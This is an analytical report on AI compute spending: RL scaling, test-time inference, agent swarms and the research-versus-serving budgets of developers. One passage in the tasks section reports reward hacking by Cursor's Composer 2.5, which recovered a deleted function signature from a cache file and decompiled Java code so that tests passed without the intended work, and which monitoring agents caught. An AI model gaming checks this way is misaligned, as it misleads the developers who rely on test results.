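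An advantage of RL over pretraining is that the chips need not all be in one place. The chips that generate attempts need only the latest parameters, and an RL update changes these so little that Cursor could compress the changes to a trillion-parameter model into a few gigabytes. During the Composer 2 run, Cursor generated attempts at sites in the United States and Europe that had no direct link to the training cluster. A developer without a single site large enough for the next pretraining run may still have enough capacity across multiple sites for a very large RL run.

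### What developers have disclosed

Developers disclose even less about the size of RL runs than about the size of pretraining runs. Most of the known figures are ratios of one model's RL compute to its predecessor's.

| Model | RL compute | Share of the base model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 10 times o1 | not disclosed |
| xAI Grok 4 | about 10 times Grok 3 | not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800 chip-hours | 3.75 percent |
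| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 FLOP (estimate) | about 20 percent |
| Nvidia Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100 chip-hours, about 10^23 FLOP | under 1 percent |
| Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning | under 10^20 FLOP (estimate) | under 0.01 percent |
| Cursor Composer 1.5 | over 20 times Composer 1 | over 100 percent |

OpenAI's figure comes from a chart in the livestream that announced o3, which plots scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. The presenters did not say what kind of compute they meant. Epoch AI concludes that it was almost certainly RL compute alone, because the first version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25 percent. A model with so little total training could hardly have answered a question. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and the idea that RL compute was growing tenfold every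 few months is based on the increase between them. Khatri and colleagues, citing xAI, report a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

The two DeepSeek figures are hard to reconcile. R1-Zero is a model related to R1 that went straight from pretraining to RL, without training on worked solutions in between. Its 3.75 percent is a share of chip-hours, and since RL performs fewer operations per chip-hour, its share of FLOP should be lower. Epoch AI's 20 percent for R1 is an outside estimate that assumes about 2 trillion generated tokens, at a cost of about $1 million. R1's training had additional stages, but they would have to be very large to explain the gap. The chip-hours are better evidence, and they suggest that the estimate for R1 is several times too high.

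The tiny shares for Nvidia and Microsoft are also misleading because, before RL, both companies fine-tuned their models on reasoning that stronger models had written. Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini. Their models therefore got much of their skill from RL that other companies had run. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so its own RL runs must have been larger.

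In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a rare indication of how much companies were spending on RL. In an essay that Epoch AI quotes, he wrote that every company was still spending little, that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working fast to reach hundreds of millions and then billions. By Epoch AI's conversion, a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would use on the order of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models used no more than that in total, so RL runs of the size Amodei predicted would have had to use most of those models' training compute or cost far more per operation than pretraining.

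The clearest case of RL overtaking pretraining comes from Cursor, which states that it scaled up RL by more than 20 times for Composer 1.5. According to Digital Applied, an agency that writes about AI products, Cursor used the same pretrained model as before, and post-training took more compute than pretraining had. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Digital Applied (2026) repeats an estimate that Cursor's own training accounted for about 85 percent of the compute behind the model. That share may include further pretraining on code as well as RL, and the estimate is third-hand.

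Cursor's figures apply less to OpenAI or Google than they seem to. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so it could spend its whole budget on later training. A company that pays for its own pretraining has to divide its budget between pretraining and later training.

### Tasks and environments

Some RL spending goes to environments rather than AI chips. An environment is everything an agent needs to attempt a task and get a score. For a coding task, this includes a codebase, a computer to run it on, tools for searching and editing, and tests that check whether the result works. Each rollout needs its own copy of the environment because the agent changes files as it works.

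Cursor runs every attempt in a separate virtual machine with a complete development environment, including a browser. One of its clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 a second. Cursor also runs a second copy of the servers behind its product, so that the model trains with the same tools customers use. Nearly all this work runs on ordinary processors, and neither the 8N rule nor a count of H100-equivalents includes it.

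Good tasks also run out as the model improves. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it always solves, and Composer 2.5 eventually solved most of its training problems. Cursor responded by selecting and creating harder ones throughout the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. For one kind of synthetic task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase with many tests, leaving the rest functional. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests check its work.

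This method saves the work of writing tasks by hand, but it leaves gaps for the model to exploit. Composer 2.5 once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a function the agent had deleted. In another case it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Both times it passed the tests without doing the work the task was supposed to teach, a problem known as reward hacking. Cursor found both cases with monitoring agents and says RL at this scale demands increasing care.

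A developer with enough chips but too few good tasks therefore cannot simply scale up reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thought suitable problems might be hard to find, write or generate in sufficient variety, and was unsure how much training on mathematics and code would help with work that no program can check. Cursor's experience suggests that software can generate more of these tasks than Epoch AI expected, at least for coding, where the tests already exist.

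### Forecasting the returns

RL had no counterpart to the scaling laws of pretraining until Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200 processors to look for one. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters, making many passes through about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the average share of correct answers.

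The results followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate after C chip-hours of RL, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain. B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

With their standard settings, Khatri and colleagues found a ceiling of 0.61, a C_mid of about 2,500 chip-hours and a B of 1.92. The model therefore makes half of its gain in the first 2,500 chip-hours. Doubling the compute brings it to 79 percent of the gain, another doubling to 93 percent, and a third to 98 percent. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes something else.

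Several changes raised the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens, the ceiling rose from 0.61 to about 0.65, but C_mid rose more than fourfold. Using many more problems per update had nearly the same effect. In both cases the better choice looked worse at the start, which is a good reason to compare fitted curves instead of early scores. Many popular refinements, such as different ways of normalising the advantage, mainly changed how fast the model reached the ceiling. A version of DeepSeek's original recipe became unstable after about 6,000 hours, when the software cut off too many attempts for exceeding the length limit.

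Khatri and colleagues tested the curve's predictions by fitting it to the first 50,000 hours of a run and continuing the run to 100,000. The later results closely followed the forecast. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours of a run with a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, also matched later results up to 45,000 hours. Repeated runs with the same settings gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

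The test is less demanding than it sounds, because a nearly level line is easier to predict than a climb. By the fitted curve, the long run had already made 93 percent of its gain at 50,000 hours, and the second half of the compute added only about 5 percent. Even so, the sigmoid did far better than a power law of the kind used for pretraining. Fitted to the same early data, the power law predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the model was levelling off at around 65 percent. Khatri and colleagues also showed that they could tell a good recipe from a bad one without running both to the end, which is what a developer most needs from a small experiment.

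It is unclear whether frontier developers will reach a similar ceiling. The largest run used about a hundredth as many chip-hours as pretraining in the worked example, although on faster chips. The curve also describes one model on one set of problems, and developers change both. It suggests that RL brings diminishing gains when the base model and tasks are fixed, but not that RL as a whole is nearly exhausted. The philosopher Toby Ord, however, expected only about one more cheap tenfold increase in RL computing power after GPT-5.

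### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

The largest change in the ceiling came from a better base model. Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, had a ceiling of 0.71 and passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. But Scout takes more compute to pretrain, so a developer with a limited budget needs to know when pretraining a better base model is a better use of money than more RL.

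Shen and colleagues studied this question in July 2026 with chess, because only a large company could afford to repeat a language model's full training dozens of times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, treating the games as text. They then fine-tuned the models on sample lines of play to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they ran RL with GRPO on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if the model found every move of the solution. In all, they tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

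Pretraining turned out to help in two ways. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL, and this relationship was almost perfect at the highest levels of RL compute, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula,

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log10(C_RL / C_ref),

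where R is the share of puzzles solved on a single attempt, L is the pretraining loss and C_RL is the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at that amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase, which depends on the number of parameters N and, more strongly, the number of pretraining tokens T. The formula treats the middle of Khatri and colleagues' curve as a straight line, so it fails once a model comes close to its ceiling.

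Better pretraining makes RL more productive, so neither is a substitute for the other. Shen and colleagues found that on a small budget it is best to spend nearly everything on pretraining, since RL achieves little with a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5 percent of the total to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters. Their formula puts the best share for RL at about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 percent for one with 680 million.

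A developer may still need to increase pretraining when the best share for RL rises. If a budget a hundred times larger moved that share from 20 to 28 percent, the developer would increase RL 140-fold and pretraining 90-fold. On this account, the pause in OpenAI's pretraining made sense because it let RL catch up from far below its best share. But a developer that held pretraining flat for years would get less and less from its RL.

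The percentages should not be applied to language models. Chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, correctness can be checked exactly, and no model in the study had more than a billion parameters. Shen and colleagues also measured the budget in FLOP. Since an operation costs more in RL than in pretraining, a developer with a budget in dollars should probably do somewhat less RL than their figures suggest. The general pattern has better support, because they also tested it on a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained mainly on mathematical text. They applied RL to 14 checkpoints saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Again, a lower loss predicted better results after RL, and more pretraining predicted faster improvement.

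Cursor found the same link in coding. It gave a model with 30 billion parameters three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed each with an identical RL run, and got higher rewards from the versions with lower loss. Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, but Cursor acted on it. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 1 scored 38.0, and Composer 1.5, trained with 20 times as much RL on the same base, scored 44.2. For Composer 2, the company switched to Kimi K2.5, pretrained it further on code and then applied RL, and the score rose to 61.3. Kimi K2.5 alone had scored only 36.0, which gave little sign of its strength as a base. The base, the extra pretraining and the RL all changed together, so their contributions to the gain can't be separated. Even so, Cursor next began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

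It remains disputed whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. One test counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. By this measure, Shen and colleagues' larger chess models barely improved with RL when given 16 attempts, and more pretraining often helped more. RL did bring out some correct moves that the models had almost never chosen before, but on hard puzzles it also made them more likely to choose wrong ones. Cursor, by contrast, reports that RL improved both Composer 2's average score and its best score across several attempts. Both results may be right, since the models differ enormously in size and the tasks have little in common. If the chess result holds for frontier models, solving problems that are now beyond those models will require better pretraining, while RL will mostly make them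 more reliable on problems they can already solve.

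## Buying performance with computation at the time of use

Once developers had reasoning models, they could improve an answer without further training by using more test-time compute, the computation a model does on a task when someone uses it. This compute can go into a longer chain of reasoning, many separate attempts from which one is chosen, or a team of agents that divide up the work.

### Longer chains of reasoning

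A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. If it has to answer at once, it has only a few passes through the network to work with. Writing out intermediate steps lets it build on earlier results and do more computation on harder questions. Many models now have an effort setting, which lets customers choose between short, cheap answers and long, expensive ones.

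OpenAI demonstrated the effect in September 2024, when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. One chart plotted o1's scores on the AIME mathematics competition against RL compute, and another against test-time (inference) compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Toby Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) works out that each axis covers about a hundredfold range. By that estimate, a hundred times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20 percent to about 80, and a hundred times as much RL compute raised it from about 33 percent to about 66.

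The points in both charts lie close to a straight line. Because the axes are logarithmic, each equal gain in score requires multiplying the amount of inference by the same factor. Each doubling adds about 9 percentage points. Ord finds much the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, although some models level off below 80 percent or climb more slowly on other tests. The amount of inference can be far out of proportion to the difficulty of the task. Ord told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that takes Ord's 10-year-old child a couple of minutes.

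A chain of reasoning can also outgrow the context window, the most text a model can consider at once (1 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol). The software then has to replace earlier text with a summary, which loses detail. Ord guesses that the returns to longer chains get somewhat worse beyond that point, but the usual scaling curves stop too early to show it.

### Many attempts at once

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

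1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success (p = 0.1), then 20 attempts include at least one success 88 percent of the time, and 44 attempts raise that to 99 percent. The attempts can run at the same time, so 20 can take little longer than one.

The attempts are rarely independent. A model may average 10 percent on a test because it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. In that case, 20 attempts still give 10 percent. Most models fall between this case and full independence.

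Even when a right answer is among the 20, someone has to find it. Picking one at random gives a 10 percent chance of being right, the same as a single attempt, which uses a twentieth of the computation. Taking the most common answer works if the wrong answers are scattered. But if the model makes one particular mistake 30 percent of the time, more attempts make that mistake more likely to be the most common answer.

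A program that checks answers does better if it rarely accepts a wrong one. Suppose about 2 of 20 attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers. It will accept the 2 right answers and about 1.8 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 53 percent of the time, and more attempts do not raise that figure. If the checker accepts only one in a hundred wrong answers, the figure rises to 92 percent. Parallel attempts therefore suit tasks whose answers are easy to check, as RL does.

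### Teams of agents

Agents in a team work on different parts of a task and exchange results. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to coordinate such a team by handing out subtasks and receiving only short conclusions, which keeps most of the raw material out of the coordinator's context window. According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, Moonshot reported that the team finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 60.6 to 78.4 percent. Neither figure measures how many more tokens the team used.

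How much time a team of agents can save depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates teams on tasks made up of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. If a task contains 100 hours of work and its longest sequence of dependent steps takes 20 hours, the team needs at least 20 hours, however many agents it has.

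Agents also duplicate work and use tokens keeping one another informed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises an analysis by Ord in which a team of four needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member wrote half as many tokens as the single agent would have, so the team could finish in half the time. Increasing the number of agents tenfold improved performance only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If the pattern continues, a hundredfold increase would be equivalent to giving one agent 9 to 25 times as many. Ord concludes that the main reason to use a team is speed.

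Anthropic finds that today's agents cooperate efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to work as long-lived peers with no hierarchy. At Cursor, a large team of agents built a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* calls the browser a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

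### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI combined all these methods to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

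First, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then reassigned agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used its coding tool Codex to pass useful findings between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

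The 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, an average of 13 million each. That is many times the context window of GPT-5.6 Sol, so an agent writing that much would have needed repeated summaries of its earlier work. If all the agents worked for the full 88 hours, one agent would have needed a century to do the same work at the same speed.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is a lot for one answer but little compared with a frontier training run. By the rules of thumb for pretraining and inference, writing 130 billion tokens takes 0.3 percent as much arithmetic as pretraining the same model on 15 trillion. The full share is higher because the agents also had to read web pages and one another's messages, which numbered 2.7 million.

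Test-time compute was only one reason for the success. The model was new and considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version partway through. Staff also decided which problem to concentrate on and which findings to share. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, and the announcement reports only the Euler and Navier–Stokes solutions.

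The method worked largely because of the Lean check. With a reliable checker, OpenAI could let thousands of agents pursue different ideas and still know when one had succeeded. Quanta Magazine reports that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Pathways AI's *Coasean Economics of Agent Swarms* predicts that teams of agents will lag on work without such strong checks, for example writing, negotiation and product design.

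Everyday tasks for agents cost far less. Clark reports that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.3 percent of SciUniverse, a set of 92 tasks in a partly automated laboratory, at about $41 per task.

### Paying once or paying every time

A developer can often reach the same performance by either training a better model or spending more on inference. Ord cites estimates from Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that it takes about 1,000 times as much inference to match the benefit of 100 times as much training. The developer pays for training once but pays for the extra inference on every use, so the cheaper choice depends on how much people will use the model.

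Suppose an extra $100 million of training would let a model give equally good answers with two cents less inference per query. The training pays for itself after

$100,000,000 / $0.02 = 5 billion queries.

A service with 50 million queries a day would recover the cost of the extra training in 100 days. One with a million a day would need almost 14 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Training is therefore the better way to improve a popular product, and extra inference is better for rare, hard problems. OpenAI would have lost money if it had spent another $100 million on training only to save a few million on inference for Navier–Stokes.

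RL was unusually cost-effective while it was still a small part of training. Ord estimates that OpenAI would have had to triple the number of reasoning tokens, and so the cost of serving its reasoning models, to get the same gain from inference alone as it got from o3's tenfold increase in RL.

### Ord's argument

Ord thinks this bargain is nearly over and that developers will have to rely increasingly on spending that recurs with every use. His argument has four steps.

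1. RL helps mainly by making longer outputs useful. In Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the companion essay, RL gives a modest boost when the length of the reasoning stays the same. The trained model can also make good use of chains about 30 times as long, and these account for most of the gain.
2. RL itself has poor returns. In the o1 charts the line for RL is half as steep as the line for inference, so it takes about 10,000 times as much RL to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.
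3. Developers can no longer afford such increases once RL takes as much compute as pretraining.
4. That leaves inference, and a developer cannot spread its cost over many users as it can with training. If the best results need 30 times as many tokens, every customer who wants them causes 30 times the cost.

Ord also uses these ratios to estimate how much RL would have to increase to match one of the old hundredfold jumps in pretraining between GPT generations. Each jump improved performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would have to increase about a millionfold. Ord calculates that doing this from Grok 4's level would take five new data centers the size of xAI's Colossus for every chip in the existing one.

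In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepted much of the first step but questioned the evidence on RL and whether the inference costs would last.

### How well the RL figures hold up

In the o1 charts, scores rise about half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute. Gains in percentage points can mislead because scores flatten near 0 and 100 percent, but the comparison also holds for the odds of a right answer. A hundred times as much RL raised the odds from about 1:2 to 2:1, a fourfold improvement. A hundred times as much inference raised them from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold improvement, or two fourfold improvements. The later o3 chart also fits this pattern, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent over four tenfold increases in RL.

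Ord notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, as one would expect if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. This adds less support because OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL GPT-5 had, so the comparison assumes part of what it is supposed to confirm.

The larger problem is that nearly all the evidence comes from one company's early models on one mathematics competition. Epoch AI objects that Ord had to read slopes from a few points on axes without numbers, and that such slopes often depend on details outsiders cannot see. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI expects that better methods, and especially better and more varied tasks, have since improved the returns.

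The amount of RL needed for a given improvement depends heavily on the recipe, the tasks and how far training has already gone. Epoch AI compares two recipes in a study of RL scaling, one of which improves more than twice as steeply as GRPO. On the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their own runs, a model goes from 20 to 80 percent of its possible gain with only about four times as much RL. This does not refute Ord's figure of 10,000, because the model was small, the problems were fixed and the curve soon levelled off.

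Even a correct exchange rate between RL and inference would apply only over a limited range. Taken literally, it implies that a model with almost no RL could match a heavily trained one by writing 100 times as much. Such a model usually cannot make good use of the extra text, as Ord explains in the first step of his argument. Epoch AI adds that RL has let models do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of test-time compute. RL and inference are therefore partly complements, and a developer that stopped improving one would get less from the other.

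Ord's ratio describes o1 and o3 reasonably well in competition mathematics, but it is weak as a general law of RL. The millionfold estimate is weaker still, because it multiplies that ratio by another rough one. The limit on cheap growth follows from the size of RL relative to pretraining, so it does not depend on Ord's ratio. Better recipes only change how much a developer gets for the money.

### How long the inference bill lasts

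Epoch AI's main reply is that the inference needed for a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Developers train smaller models to do the same work, often by distilling larger ones. They also reduce the computation needed to generate each token and train models to reason more briefly.

On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months. That is about fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate of fivefold to tenfold a year. If the cost fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

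Epoch AI admits that the decline could slow. Models below a certain size probably cannot be capable general agents, and heavily distilled models seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar work. Distilled models also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so benchmark results may exaggerate the savings. Epoch AI also counted cheaper chips among the causes of the decline, but the hourly price of renting a chip rose in 2026.

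Rapidly falling inference costs also weaken the case for spending more on training. In the break-even example, suppose the two-cent saving shrinks fivefold a year as inference gets cheaper. A service with a steady 5 billion queries a year would then save at most about $62 million, however long it ran, and would not recover the $100 million.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly discussing different costs. Epoch AI tracks the cost of what models can already do, whereas Ord is concerned with the cost of improving on it. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, an earlier essay by Ord, argues that better algorithms reduce the computation needed at every level of quality but don't change the factor by which it must grow for each improvement. If the next improvement takes ten times as much computation today, it will still take ten times as much next year, but from a lower starting point.

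Both can be right. If costs fall tenfold a year and the most demanding users increase their computation tenfold, last year's abilities cost a tenth as much while those users' bills stay the same. The newest abilities will always be expensive to use, but none need stay expensive for long. To judge whether the initial price is a burden, one should also compare it with the cost of having people do the work, a point Epoch AI credits to Ryan Greenblatt.

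### When inference pays for more than one answer

Developers can spread inference costs over many users when the output is reusable, so the claim that they cannot is true only of answers that matter to one customer. OpenAI paid to find the Navier–Stokes proof once, and any number of people can now use it. The same is true of software or a drug design. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on LessWrong, raises the related objection that a single $100,000 query might be worth the price if it solved an open research problem. Steeply rising costs matter less when success is very valuable and a near miss is worth little.

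Developers can also use inference to produce training data. Suppose a model solves a tenth of a set of problems on a single attempt. The developer lets it make 20 attempts at each, keeps the solutions that pass a check, and trains the next model on them. If the next model solves most of these problems on its first attempt, customers no longer have to pay for 20 attempts. The developer pays for the extra attempts once and spreads the cost over all later use.

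Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, distinguishes inference during deployment from inference during training. Inference during training might revive pretraining by supplying better data. It might also lead to a cycle known as iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model uses extra computation to produce better answers than it normally could, a new model learns to give such answers directly, and the process repeats.

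No one knows how far the cycle can go. Nvidia and Microsoft gained a lot by training on the reasoning of stronger models, but that is easier than using a model's own outputs to push beyond the best model available. A weak checker would also let mistakes into the training data. And some tasks take a lot of work even without false starts. Training can save an agent from trying 20 wrong approaches to a large program, but the agent still has to write the program. Epoch AI observes that harder tasks often need more steps, and that RL does not seem to fit noticeably more steps into each pass through the network.

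The recurring cost is real for long, individual tasks, but much smaller where developers can reuse the results or train on them. This supports a weaker conclusion than Ord's in 2025, which was that developers may have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. Ord has since become more cautious. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord expects developers to keep increasing all three kinds of compute, perhaps in a ratio of 3:1:2 for pretraining, RL and inference, and expects scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half. Ord expected at most a mild slowdown in 2026 and a noticeable one from 2027, so the main test of the forecast is still to come.

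## How the money divides between final runs, experiments and customers

The share of compute spending that goes to serving customers fell at Anthropic, from about 44 percent in the first half of 2025 to about 27 percent a year later, and probably rose at OpenAI. These figures come from company accounts and are best for Anthropic. They allow a rough test of Ord's argument that developers must rely more and more on computation at the time of use, which implies that the share should grow. Both companies spent far more on research than the cost of the training runs that produced their released models would suggest.

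### Final runs and the rest of research

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on R&D compute at three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which put final runs such as GPT-4.5's at about $500 million. The other two are the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

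| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The Chinese companies' R&D totals come from their own documents, but the cost of their final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu took the training FLOP of each released model from Epoch AI's database, or guessed a range where the developer had disclosed too little, and converted the FLOP to dollars. Because a company pays for a model months before releasing it, they matched each period of spending with the models that came out one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In each repetition they applied the same price and utilisation to every model,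 because the errors in separate guesses would partly cancel out and make the result look more precise than it is.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one product, a video model called Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its training cost at $18 million, with a 90 percent interval from $5 million to $51 million. Their central estimate for all of MiniMax's final runs is only about $32 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2 percent, with an interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is somewhat too low because it leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments behind them.

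Z.ai's total covers mainly rented computing and omits the hardware it owns, so the true share of final runs may be below 12.3 percent. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for chip utilization in reinforcement learning (RL), 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The lower range would make RL roughly three times as expensive and raise the share of final runs at companies that did a lot of RL. These errors are unlikely to be large enough to raise that share from a tenth or a fifth to more than half.

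Final runs would make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If a chip-hour yielded half as much arithmetic in experiments as in final runs, final runs that took 10 percent of the spending would account for 18 percent of the FLOP.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods others have tested. MiniMax has the highest share, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, has a share close to OpenAI's, and most of MiniMax's lead disappears when Hailuo is excluded. Three companies are also too few to show whether the expectation was right.

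The finding matters for the debate about flat pretraining because a company can hold spending on final runs steady while its research budget grows quickly. If OpenAI had again spent $500 million on final runs in 2025, when its R&D compute cost about $9 billion, their share would have fallen to under 6 percent. Outsiders could not have inferred the other $8.5 billion from the size of OpenAI's models.

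### Research and customers in 2025

Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, come from reporting by The Information, a technology news site. The site reported the first figure as the cost of training models. Epoch AI calculated the second from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying a product. Those costs were therefore 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI assumed that all of them were for inference. On these figures, serving customers accounted for 40 percent of compute spending.

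Epoch AI calls the estimates somewhat speculative. Direct costs can include customer support and payment fees, which would mean that serving customers cost less than $2.7 billion. A company may also record the cost of free users elsewhere, which would mean that serving cost more. The reported revenue and losses were projections from December 2025 that The Information described as "optimistic".

Anthropic's later accounts support the $6.8 billion sum of Epoch AI's two figures for 2025, but can't confirm how Epoch AI divides it. In October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus US companies must file before they offer shares to the public, and in November it amended the document to add a third quarter of accounts. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, the amended version gives $4.381 billion of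 compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025. About $2.05 billion of that fell in the third quarter. Epoch AI's total would require another $2.4 billion in the fourth, which is a plausible increase.

MiniMax and Z.ai spent an even smaller share of their compute money on serving customers. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of the year. Their revenue was only $53 million and $27 million, so the small shares mostly reflect how few paying customers they had. MiniMax's R&D figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives almost the same amount for these nine months as Denain and Wu give for a twelve-month period that includes the last quarter of 2024, and both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D compute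 in that quarter.

### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Press accounts of the S-1 seem to contradict each other about Anthropic's compute spending in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that amount for the six months to June, on revenue of $16.286 billion. Kahn's *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) gives $2.4 billion for serving tokens to customers and another $9.7 billion for research and development computing and infrastructure. Together these come to $12.1 billion, 35 percent more than the apparent total in EconoTimes.

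The $9.7 billion is most likely Anthropic's whole R&D expense, including researchers' pay, and only part of it was spent on computing. Kahn's own article supports this, since it reports that Anthropic earns more than two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. If compute had cost $12.1 billion, the company would have earned only $1.35 per dollar of compute in the half-year. With $8.945 billion, it earned $1.82, and Sacra gives $2.08 for the second quarter alone.

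If serving cost $2.4 billion, about $6.5 billion of the $8.945 billion was left for research, and the remaining $3.2 billion of the R&D expense went mostly to staff. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) divides the same total slightly differently, with less than a third going to serve customers. Just under a third would be near $3 billion for serving, leaving near $6 billion for research. The difference might be the cost of serving free users, if Anthropic does not count it in the cost of revenue.

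These press accounts do not break down the $9.7 billion, so they don't show exactly how much went to research compute. But under either division, Anthropic spent at least twice as much on computing for research as on computing for customers.

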